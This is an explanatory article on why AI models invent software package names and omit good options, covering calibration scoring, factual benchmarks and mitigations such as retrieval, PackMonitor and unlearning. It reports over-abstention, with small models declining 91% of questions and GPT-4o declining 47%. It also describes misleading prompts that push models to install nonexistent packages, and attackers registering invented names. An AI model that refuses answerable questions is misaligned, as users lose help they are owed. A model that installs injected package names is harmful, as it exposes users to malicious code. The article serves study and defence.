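| Model | Model's own probabilities | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
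| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This error may be larger or smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% of them right. The gap in the table is harder to dismiss, since the models and the participants judged the same kinds of answers.

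In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were least confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

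Long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An invented package may therefore seem more credible with a usage example and a list of options than as a bare name, even though those details are invented too.

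Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses where the two matched, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This reanalysis of existing responses is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

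Better warnings did not help participants answer more trivia questions correctly themselves. They lacked the knowledge to replace a wrong answer, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. A user who doubts a package name is in a better position, because a registry search can show whether the name exists.

The three models are old, but the main finding is about how people read explanations, which has probably changed less than the models have. The results are less certain to apply to lists, because Steyvers and colleagues tested single answers and acknowledge that longer, open-ended responses may be different.

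### The cost of constant hedging

Attaching the same warning to every recommendation would keep a model from sounding overconfident, but it wouldn't help users choose. If every entry in the PDF list carried the note "this package may not exist", users couldn't use the note to tell INVENTED-NAME from pdfplumber. They would either distrust all five names or learn to ignore the warning. The raters' dislike of doubt is partly reasonable for this reason.

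Declining to answer has a greater downside, because the user also loses the answers the model would have gotten right. When Moon told the small open models never to abstain, they answered 35–61% of the questions correctly. With the "I abstain" instruction, they declined 91% of questions on average. Larger models can be too cautious as well. Moon cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold for answering was only 10%.

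The right amount of caution, like the right length for a list, depends on whether anyone checks the names, and it can be calculated with the grading formula. Suppose a user will look up every name, and the time wasted on an invented one does a ninth as much harm as a good one does good. The penalty is then 1/9, and a name is worth including if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. For a coding agent that installs packages automatically, an invented name might do 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, so the agent should install a package only if it is more than 99% sure of the name.

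A model that talks to a person can answer, abstain, or give a doubtful name with a warning. The warning is most useful if it appears only beside the doubtful name and tells the user what to check. Dasu and colleagues found hedged answers in which code followed the warning, but a warning alone does not make the code safe to run.

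## Testing whether confidence matches the facts

An evaluator can test a model's confidence by collecting many of its claims, getting the model's probability for each, and checking how many are true. If the model is calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims it gives a 90% probability will be true. The test needs many claims because a single claim is either true or false, which can't show whether 90% was the right probability.

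### Choosing what to test

"How confident are you in this recommendation?" is a poor test question because an answer of "90%" could refer to any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | How to establish the truth | Failure in the PDF example |
|---|---|---|
| This package exists | A registry record dated before the answer | INVENTED-NAME |
| It does what the user asked | Its documentation and a trial on suitable files | tabula, which formats plain-text tables |
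| The list contains the best option | A reference set with stated criteria and a date | The five names without Docling |

The evaluator should test each claim separately:

1. Put many requests to the model and save its answers.
2. Get a probability for one kind of claim about each answer.
3. Establish the truth from a source other than the model. A second chat model is not a good source, since it may make the same mistake.
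4. Group the claims by probability, and compare each group's average probability with the share that turned out to be true.

The probability and the verdict must both refer to the answer the model actually gave, a rule Kim and Kang (2026) set in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. When they measured the probability of the correct answer instead, it was 0.46 lower on average in one of their setups.

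### Scoring a hundred package names

Suppose a model names 100 packages and gives a probability that each one exists.

| Probability given | Names | Names that exist | Share that exist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 72 | 90% | 5 points |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram shows these results as points, with the probability on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Both points here, (0.95, 0.90) and (0.70, 0.50), fall below it, so the model is overconfident.

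Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

where n_b is the number of claims in group b, N is the total, conf_b is the group's average probability and acc_b is the share of its claims that are true. In this case it is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

The Brier score works on individual claims. It is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

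Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Each of the 72 existing names that the model gave 95% adds 0.05² to the total, and each of the 8 invented ones adds 0.95². Each name it gave 70% adds 0.30² if it exists and 0.70² if it does not. The total is 13.2, and dividing it by the 100 names gives a Brier score of 0.132. Lower is better, and a model that gave every name 50% would score 0.25.

Miscalibration accounts for only 0.010 of the Brier score of 0.132. If the model had given 90% and 50% instead of 95% and 70%, its calibration error would have been 0, but its Brier score would still have been 0.122 because it cannot tell which names within each group exist.

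A hundred names are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if 70% had been the right probability for the smaller group, there would have been about a 5% chance that ten or fewer of its twenty names existed. Real tests are harder still because current models invent few names. At Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.6%, an evaluator would need about 1,400 names to find 50 invented ones.

### Scoring completeness

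Suppose the same model lists libraries in each of 50 software categories and gives each list a 90% probability of containing the best option. Reference sets show that 30 of the lists, or 60%, contain it, which is 30 points below the model's stated confidence. With 50 categories, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 46% to 72%, so chance alone can't explain the gap.

This model's confidence matches the facts much less closely for its lists than for its names. An evaluator who pooled all 150 claims would get a calibration error of 0.15 and miss the difference.

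Completeness also takes much more work to test, because each category needs its own reference set. If a set is missing the best library, the evaluator may mark a wrong claim as right.

### Why calibration is not enough

A calibrated model can still be useless for finding invented names. In the hundred-name case, 82 of the names exist. If the model had given every name 82% confidence, its calibration error would have been 0, but a user would have had no reason to check one name before another.

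The Brier score is worse for the constant 82% (0.148) than for the overconfident model (0.132), which at least gave lower probabilities to a group with more invented names. The difference is clearer in AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one. AUROC is 0.72 for the overconfident model and 0.5, no better than guessing, for the constant 82%.

The problem is worse when inventions are rare. If Haiku 4.5 gave every package it named a 96% chance of existing, its calibration error would be below 0.01 and its Brier score about 0.035. Both would look excellent only because most of the names exist. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on similar sets of claims.

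*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. Calibration doesn't help a coding agent that has 40% confidence in a package name and installs the package anyway.

### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the researchers show the model the question and its own full answer, then ask for a number from 0 to 100.

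Another way to measure confidence is to read the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Multiplying them would make long names look doubtful just because they have more tokens, so Kim and Kang take the geometric mean. For a name with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216 and the geometric mean is 0.6. This method requires access to the token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

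The evaluator can also ask the model whether its answer is true or false and read the probability of the token for "true". This measure is called P(True).

The last method, agreement, needs only repeated answers. The evaluator asks the same question, say, ten times and counts how often the same answer comes back. Semantic entropy is a version that allows for differences in wording. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, a second model checks which answers imply each other, and those that do form a group. The entropy is

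H = −Σ p(C) × ln p(C)

where p(C) is the share of the probability that falls in group C. If seven of ten equally weighted answers recommend pdfplumber in various words and three recommend PyMuPDF, H is 0.61. If all ten recommend pdfplumber, H is 0, which counts as complete confidence. For bare package names, the evaluator can usually skip the grouping step and compare spellings.

### How well the methods work now

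Kim and Kang compared stated percentages with token probabilities in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B from 2026. They tested each model on four sets of factual questions, for 20 combinations of model and question set. For each question, they kept the model's answer fixed and measured that answer's token probability after different prompts. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations.

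| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated percentages were off by 43 points on average. They separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did when the researchers measured those probabilities after the bare question, but worse when the researchers used the original prompt. The same answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. On each of the two measures, changing the prompt changed which method was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, and a similar shift appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters. A claim that one method is better therefore means little without the exact prompt.

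Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. The models' percentages barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and the models favoured their own wrong answers. An invented package name is a plausible wrong answer that the model itself produced, so asking the model for a percentage may not expose it.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked directly for their confidence as a percentage, gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. How widely a model spread its probability over possible tokens was a much better guide to whether its answer was right.

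Calibration can also get worse on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that combines two others by averaging the stated confidence of the answers that agree with the majority. Before calibration training, its error was 0.18 on questions like those later used in the training and 0.31 on other kinds. For token probabilities, the Brier score on the other kinds was 0.31, worse than giving 50% to every answer. Good results on trivia are therefore weak evidence about package names, which none of these comparisons tested.

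### Questions with several right answers

Most comparisons use questions with one right answer, but the PDF request has eight. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) show why the number of right answers matters. They wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each and used them to test 15 methods on models from 2024. The table shows accuracy and average confidence for Llama 3.1 70B.

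| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Stated percentage | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Semantic entropy, as a confidence score | 60.8% | 45.2% |
| Agreement across samples | 51.3% | 35.9% |

When a question had one correct answer, the agreement among the model's answers was close to its accuracy. With six correct answers, accuracy rose but agreement fell, because the model alternated between them. Agreement fell more in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model knew more of the answers.

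Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request for a headache drug. Eighteen of 20 answers are correct, with 12 recommending ibuprofen and 6 recommending acetaminophen. Acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3, even though it is a correct answer.

P(True) is the probability a model gives when asked whether its answer is correct. It changed less because the model judges one finished answer at a time, but it was still far too high. Wang and colleagues found that such follow-up questions were generally not very good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

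Their solution is to add up the probabilities of the sampled answers, so that correct alternatives no longer count against each other. It worked better than the existing methods when questions had different numbers of correct answers. With package names, one weakness is that the sum would also include the probability of any invented name the model often gives.

### Why agreement can mislead

A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is correct. In Spracklen and colleagues' repeated prompts, 58% of the invented names appeared more than once in ten runs. An evaluator who accepted any name that appeared at least twice would have accepted most of the invented ones. Requiring a name to appear in all ten runs would still have let through 43% of them, and semantic entropy would have scored those names as completely certain.

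A strict rule also removes real packages. In the earlier example with seven libraries, the rarest appears in about 9% of three-name lists. Across ten lists, there is a more than 75% chance that it would appear at most once, even if it were the best option. Under greedy decoding, the rule would be useless, since almost every name would recur in every list.

Asking other models for the same information is a better test, since most invented names come from only one or a few models. But Churilov found 104 names that all five of his 2026 models had invented. That is about one in six of the 605 different names invented by Haiku 4.5, one of the five, though the models didn't necessarily invent the shared names in answer to the same prompts.

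Churilov suggests two reasons for these shared mistakes. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, and several companies may train their models on the same tutorials. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. Four of the shared names are real modules in Ember, a JavaScript framework, but they come inside Ember's main package and can't be installed separately. If five models recommended installing one of these modules, their agreement would reflect a shared misunderstanding.

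Agreement between lists does not show that they are complete either. Ten answers to the PDF request could all name the same five libraries and omit Docling, and their agreement would not reveal the omission. Models from different companies could agree just as closely, since they tend to favour the same well-known libraries.

### How factual benchmarks treat errors and abstentions

Several public benchmarks score confidence or abstention. Their scoring rules differ enough to change which model looks best.

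For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) selected and corrected 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA. A grading model marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is an F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The table shows three of their results from September 2025, with the last column calculated from the others.

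| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o has a higher F1 than Claude Opus 4 even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. As with lists, a guess raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would improve its score with any guess that is more than 28% likely to be right. F1 therefore discourages guessing less than its treatment of abstentions suggests.

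Newer results for this benchmark may not measure abstention. The research organisation Epoch AI reports only the share of correct answers for its version, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has told models in the prompt that a wrong guess carries no penalty and is more useful than "I don't know". With this instruction, the share of questions declined fell from 15% on average to under 1% among the models that Epoch AI retested.

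AA-Omniscience penalises errors more heavily. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including software engineering. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

which is the earlier grading formula with a penalty of 1. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have come fourth.

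The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. A model can therefore have a low rate even if most of the answers it gives are wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lower rates at launch, 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right, which means it got about 22% wrong.

Scores have since risen sharply. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Comparing these scores with those from 2025 therefore probably understates the improvement.

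The leading models reached their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right answer did good, Carbon would still score above zero, but Fable 5.1 would score far below it. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, or it would have been in the top three.

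Scale Labs publishes a ranking for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, and uses each model's stated confidence to calculate its root-mean-square calibration error. This calculation squares each group's gap, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. In the hundred-name case, the error would be 0.10 instead of 0.08. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these results from Scale AI, dated 1 May 2026.

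| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |

Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy, so Gemini comes first despite having the largest calibration error of the four. All four errors are large, but they partly reflect how hard the exam is. A model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would have an error of 44 points if it got 46% right, and 5 points if it got 85% right on an easier test. Some of the exam's reference answers are also wrong or ambiguous, which adds to the error when a model confidently gives a correct answer that is marked wrong.

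### What these scores leave out about recommendations

These benchmarks mostly ask for one short, checkable answer. One AA-Omniscience example asks which version of NumPy first supported a particular option. The question names the library, so the model can get the version number wrong but doesn't need to invent a package. Jackson and colleagues removed or rewrote questions without a single clear answer, so "Which library is best for my PDFs?" would not qualify.

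The scoring does not suit lists either. Under Haas and colleagues' rules, an answer that names several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. A careful list of five suitable libraries would get no credit, and the score would not show that Docling was missing. Tone does not affect the score, because a wrong answer is marked wrong even if it begins with "I'm not sure, but".

The error rates on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience do not apply to package recommendations, because both benchmarks favour questions that earlier models got wrong. Models therefore make more mistakes on them than on routine requests. Haiku 4.5 was wrong in more than half of its attempts on AA-Omniscience but invented only 3.6% of the packages it named in Churilov's test.

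A model's caution may not carry over from one task to another either. Before Epoch AI changed its prompt, Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the SimpleQA Verified questions, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Churilov's programming prompts, Haiku declined 1.3%. The tasks are very different, and most programming requests have a workable answer, so the low figure is not a fault in itself. But someone who chose Haiku because it often admits ignorance about trivia could not expect it to do the same when recommending a library.

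## What retrieval, registry checks and retraining change

Developers can reduce invented package names by giving the model information before it answers, restricting what it writes, checking the finished answer, or changing the model's weights. In tests on small open models, several of these methods removed most of the invented names. They are much less effective at adding missing options, because most only filter names the model was already likely to write.

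### Early results for three methods

Spracklen and colleagues tried three methods on two models from 2023. They added package information to the prompt (retrieval), asked the models to check the package names they had given (self-review), and trained the models further on answers without invented packages (fine-tuning). The table shows the share of package names that the models invented.

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
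|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-review | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Combining all three methods gave the lowest rates, 2.40% and 9.32%, but fine-tuning alone did almost as well. Fine-tuning also made both models worse at writing code.

### Retrieval before the answer

Spracklen and colleagues built their retrieval system from the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI. They had a Llama 2 model write questions that each package could help answer, which gave 65,000 statements, each linking a package to a kind of question. For every request, the system found the five statements closest in meaning and added them to the prompt. The model answering the request still wrote the package names itself, so it could ignore the ones it received or add invented ones.

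Djire and colleagues tested retrieval and six other defences on their eight small open models. The table shows the average share of invented names, calculated from their results for each model. The misleading prompts told the model to install a package that does not exist.

| Language | Normal prompts, no defence | Retrieval | Self-review | Misleading prompts, no defence | Retrieval | Self-review |
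|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 11% | 19% | 73% | 38% | 53% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 36% | 18% | 76% | 58% | 57% |
| Ruby | 35% | 12% | 32% | 86% | 78% | 75% |
| Rust | 38% | 13% | 33% | 57% | 63% | 54% |
| All four | 30% | 18% | 26% | 73% | 59% | 60% |

On normal prompts, retrieval had the lowest average rate of the seven defences. According to the paper's abstract, it improved results for 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the detailed results show an improvement in 24. In 19 of those 24, retrieval also beat every other defence.

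JavaScript was the exception. Retrieval raised the rate for seven of the eight models. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the npm index or the retrieval settings. Developers can't assume that a retrieval system built for one registry will work as well for another.

With misleading prompts, either retrieval or self-review was the best defence in 29 of the 32 combinations. With either method, models still invented about 60% of the names on average. Retrieval cut the rate for Gemma 3 4B in Python from 77.2% to 11.4%, but raised the average rate in Rust.

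*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieval helped only slightly in four of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With Llama 3 8B, retrieval lowered the share of invented package names from 4.93% to 4.79% but raised the share of answers containing one from 6.4% to 7.1%. The model named more packages with retrieval, which gave it more chances to invent one.

None of these results shows how much retrieval would help a leading commercial model. The newer models that Churilov tested invent far fewer options to begin with, and they may also use retrieved information better than small models do.

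### Changing how the model picks tokens

In Djire and colleagues' test, greedy decoding lowered the average rate of invented packages from 29.7% to 25.6%. It also had the highest Package Utility, their measure of how well the recommended packages match a reference set. They conclude that it offers the best average balance between fewer inventions and useful recommendations. Retrieval lowered the rate much more, but they don't seem to have measured its Package Utility.

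Greedy decoding also produced fewer real names. In Python, the eight models gave about 60,000 real names with ordinary decoding, 53,000 with retrieval and 39,000 with greedy decoding. For the smallest DeepSeek model, greedy decoding raised the rate of invented names in all four languages; in Rust, the rate rose from 49.1% to 70.7%.

More elaborate decoding rules did worse on average. One of them, DoLa, compares predictions from a model's early and late layers and favours tokens that are more likely in the late ones. Its average rate was 38.0%, higher than with no defence. None of these rules checks whether a name exists. If the user's prompt contains a false name, the model becomes more likely to repeat it, and the rules may strengthen that tendency.

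### How PackMonitor restricts package names

PackMonitor prevents the model from completing an unlisted package name in an install command. It relies on a complete list of valid names, which Liu, Liu and colleagues took from PyPI.

Suppose, for example, that someone adapted PackMonitor to npm and gave it a list from December 2025, before anyone had registered the invented name react-codeshift. As in the earlier illustration, the model has written "react-code" and gives "shift" a probability of 0.55 and "mod" 0.45.

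1. A parser follows the answer as the model writes it. It leaves ordinary prose and code alone, but switches the restriction on when an install command appears in a code block.
2. A deterministic finite automaton, built in advance from the list, tracks the characters of the name so far. It works like a map of all the listed names, with a branch wherever two names diverge.
3. The program checks every possible next token, one character at a time. "mod" passes because it leads to react-codemod, which is on the list. "shift" fails because no listed name starts that way.
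4. The program sets the probability of every failing token to zero and rescales the rest. The probability of "mod" rises from 0.45 to 1.
5. The model can end the name with a space or a new line only if the characters form a complete listed name. The program then applies the same check to any further names in the command.

PackMonitor took 4.4 seconds to build its automaton from about 700,000 names. It does this once, then reloads the result in under 0.1 seconds. Answers took 7–28% longer with PackMonitor. The largest increase was about 0.6 seconds, for CodeLlama, although the paper's summary puts the maximum at 0.3 seconds.

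### What the zero means

In the tests, PackMonitor reduced the share of invented names from 3.3–8.4% to zero for all five models. The tasks came from HFuzzer, a testing program that uses another language model to write requests meant to provoke invented names.

This result follows almost directly from the design. The model can't complete an invented name in an install command, but only if the parser recognises the command and the list is correct. The tests are good evidence that the software works as intended on these answers.

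The parser must recognise where a package name begins. The version in the paper looks for `pip install` inside code blocks, so it would not restrict the names in a bulleted list of five PDF libraries or in import statements. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge they have not covered requirements files, other configuration files or the full workflow of a coding agent. This gap is large because install commands were rare in the answers that Spracklen and colleagues collected.

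The list must also be right. With an npm list from February 2026, PackMonitor would allow react-codeshift, because the name was registered by then. It would also allow `pip install tabula` and `pip install camelot`, which install real packages that have nothing to do with PDF tables.

Restricting the model to real package names one token at a time could even create this kind of mistake. If the model has started to write an invented name, it has to finish with a real name that begins with the same letters, regardless of what that package does. The user would then install an unsuitable package without an error, whereas installing the invented one would probably have failed. The tests checked whether packages existed and did not measure how often this happens.

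PackMonitor left the models' scores unchanged on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. This is weak evidence that PackMonitor is harmless, because solutions to such problems should rarely need install commands.

### Checking the finished answer

Spracklen and colleagues tested self-review by asking each model whether the packages it had recommended were valid. If the model rejected any, it had to write a new answer without them, up to five times. This reduced DeepSeek's rate of invented packages by 19% but CodeLlama's by only 3%, because CodeLlama called most names valid.

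Djire and colleagues also found that the benefit of self-review depended on the model. Self-review worked best for Llama 3.1 8B, lowering the rate in Python from 24.5% to 10.8%, but it doubled the rate for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. When the models wrote complete programs, self-review increased the number of both real and invented packages.

A registry lookup uses a program, rather than the model's judgement, to compare each name with the registry and remove any that aren't listed. It needs only the model's answer, so it also works for closed models. Like PackMonitor, it can remove every unregistered name it finds, but it leaves a gap where PackMonitor would have the model write a different name.

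Spracklen and colleagues consider this kind of filter ineffective against attackers, who can register an invented name so that it passes the check. They think a list of trusted packages would work better but would need constant updating. PackMonitor is also vulnerable to attackers registering invented names when its list is the whole registry. A lookup still easily solves the problem for users who are only concerned about wasting time on names that don't exist.

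### Fine-tuning and its cost

Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek and CodeLlama on about 560,000 answers from their main experiment, after removing the invented packages. DeepSeek's HumanEval score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues later retested the released versions of these models. DeepSeek fell from 72.6% to 45.7% and CodeLlama from 18.3% to 4.3%. The different starting scores suggest that the two tests used different settings, but DeepSeek lost about 26 percentage points in both. The size of CodeLlama's drop is less certain. The fine-tuned models also often failed to follow instructions on how to format their answers.

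Training on a few examples can also fix those examples without fixing the wider problem. In a test of model editing, Liu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder on 50 prompts that often led it to invent options. The rate of invention fell from 41% to 2% on those prompts, but only from 44% to 21% on others of the same kind.

### Editing a small part of the model

BOUND, the editing method from Liu, Zhao and colleagues described earlier, changes much less of the model. It compares the scores that the model gives to the opening tokens of invented and valid names, then makes small additions to the five weight matrices that most affect this comparison. The training also keeps the model's other predictions close to the original.

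The additions take up 731 kilobytes on average, compared with 14 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned model, and training takes about 83 seconds. HumanEval scores changed by less than 2 percentage points.

On held-out prompts, the share of answers with at least one invented package fell from 86% to 31%. These prompts had usually produced invented packages, so ordinary requests would have started from a lower rate. The improvement carried over better to install commands than to code. In install commands, the share of invented names fell by 34.0% of its original level.

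Liu, Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the edited models still named real packages. The share of answers with at least one real package rose from 80% to 82% on average, although it fell from 80% to 74% for Qwen3 8B. Other methods did badly on this check. After full fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B invented no packages in its install commands, but only because it no longer named any there.

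### Unlearning invented names

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, used unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular outputs. They call their method Adaptive Unlearning. It repeats the following steps:

1. The model answers a set of prompts, and a program checks the package names against PyPI.
2. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while holding the rest of the text close to the original model.
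3. When a prompt stops producing inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewrites it in different words and the process starts again.

The rewording keeps the model from learning to avoid mistakes only on particular prompts. In one comparison, the mistake rate on held-out prompts was 12.7% without rewording and 3.9% after six rounds of it.

The main test used two DeepSeek models and 20 Python prompts chosen because they led to many inventions. The table shows the results on 40 new prompts. Coding scores are averages over four sets of programming problems.

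| Model | Invented names before | After | Coding score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 21.23% | 2.56% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite 16B | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The reductions are large, but each of the 40 test prompts reworded one of the 20 training prompts, so the results show that the improvement survives a change of wording, not whether it extends to other programming tasks. BOUND's reduction of about two thirds is smaller, but it was measured on hundreds of prompts that were not rewordings of the training prompts.

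Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues say the effect is isolated to package names, but their measurements only partly support this. They compared the predictions of the original and retrained 7B models using a measure where 0 means no change. It was 1.42 for package questions and 0.08 for code, but 0.99 for general instructions, so the model's behaviour on those had changed considerably too.

A simpler unlearning method, which trains the model away from the invented names, lowered the rate to 7.2% in the 7B model and 13.8% in the 16B model, and left both models' coding scores almost unchanged. For the larger model, a developer would therefore have to choose between fewer invented names and better code.

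### What happens to the missing option

A method can lower the invention rate without adding better options to the list. The table applies each method to the PDF answer that includes INVENTED-NAME and omits Docling, the best choice in the example.

| Method | INVENTED-NAME | Docling |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a package index | less likely | can appear if the index includes it and its description matches the request |
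| PackMonitor | impossible in a recognised install command | gets no special help, and is impossible there if the list is too old |
| Self-review | goes if the model rejects it | can appear only if the model thinks of it when it rewrites the answer |
| Registry lookup | goes | still missing |
| Fine-tuning, editing or unlearning | less likely | becomes more likely mainly if the training answers include it |
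| Live search | probably less likely | can appear if the model reads a page that mentions it |

Retrieval can supply libraries that the model never learned about, but the design of the index limits which ones. Spracklen and colleagues' system could not retrieve a library outside the 20,000 most popular. Its index also averaged more than three statements per library, so the five closest statements might describe only two libraries.

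BOUND and Adaptive Unlearning both reinforce valid names that the model already gives. If a model never mentions Docling during this training, neither method trains it to recommend Docling. Both methods could make omissions worse by concentrating probability on fewer names.

An example from Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues shows this concentration. The prompt asked how to write a high-performance web framework. During training, the probabilities of two invented names fell towards zero, while uvicorn and wsgiref rose from near zero to near certainty. Both exist, but wsgiref comes with Python's standard library, so the user doesn't need to install it. The training rewarded the model for naming wsgiref because it exists, whether or not it was a good recommendation.

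### Whether live search finds better options

Live search is the most promising way to find newer libraries, because it doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested six models without search tools by asking for the command to copy a named code repository, which requires knowing who owns it. The models gave the wrong owner 0.9% of the time for repositories from before 2019 and 92.4% of the time for ones published in 2025.

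The test used few repositories and supplied their names. When a user asks for the best PDF library, the model also has to find the name.

Whether search finds the best library depends on the query. If a model searches for "pdfplumber or Camelot for PDF tables", it has narrowed the choice to libraries it could name without searching. A query about extracting tables from scientific PDFs can also return others.

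The result also depends on which pages rank well. If the model reads only Camelot's comparison page, it can find seven of the eight libraries in the reference set but not Docling, the best option for the user. The benchmark by Soric and colleagues includes Docling, but a model that reads only that paper will miss tabula-py, unstructured and tablers, and its recall will be much lower.

Agents don't always consult the information available to them. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library and told them to use it, but in 24% of trials the agents never opened it. More capable models used the library more. Because the agents were given a library, the experiment doesn't show how often they skip a web search when choosing one.

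OpenRouter's tests of Claude Opus 5 showed that searching longer can make lists more complete. These tests are probably the best available evidence that search reduces omissions, but they used questions with factual answers, not questions about which option was best.

There is much less evidence for software libraries. Twist and Zhang found that the new dependencies coding agents added to real projects were mostly testing and development tools, and that agents generally followed each programming language's conventions. Their results don't separate the effect of live search from the effects of the model's training or the existing project.

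A direct test would give the same model the same requests with and without search, then compare its lists with a dated reference set. No such study of library recommendations seems to have been published. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned, related experiment that will tell two coding tools to use external libraries but will not name any. It will test whether one library usually accounts for more than half of the choices and whether both tools favour the same one. This would measure how narrow the tools' choices are, but not whether search would widen them.

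## How to check a recommended list before acting on it

Looking up a package in its registry takes seconds and exposes most invented names. It doesn't show whether the package does the right job, who wrote it, or whether the list omits a better one, so a user needs further checks before installing anything.

### When the package exists but is the wrong one

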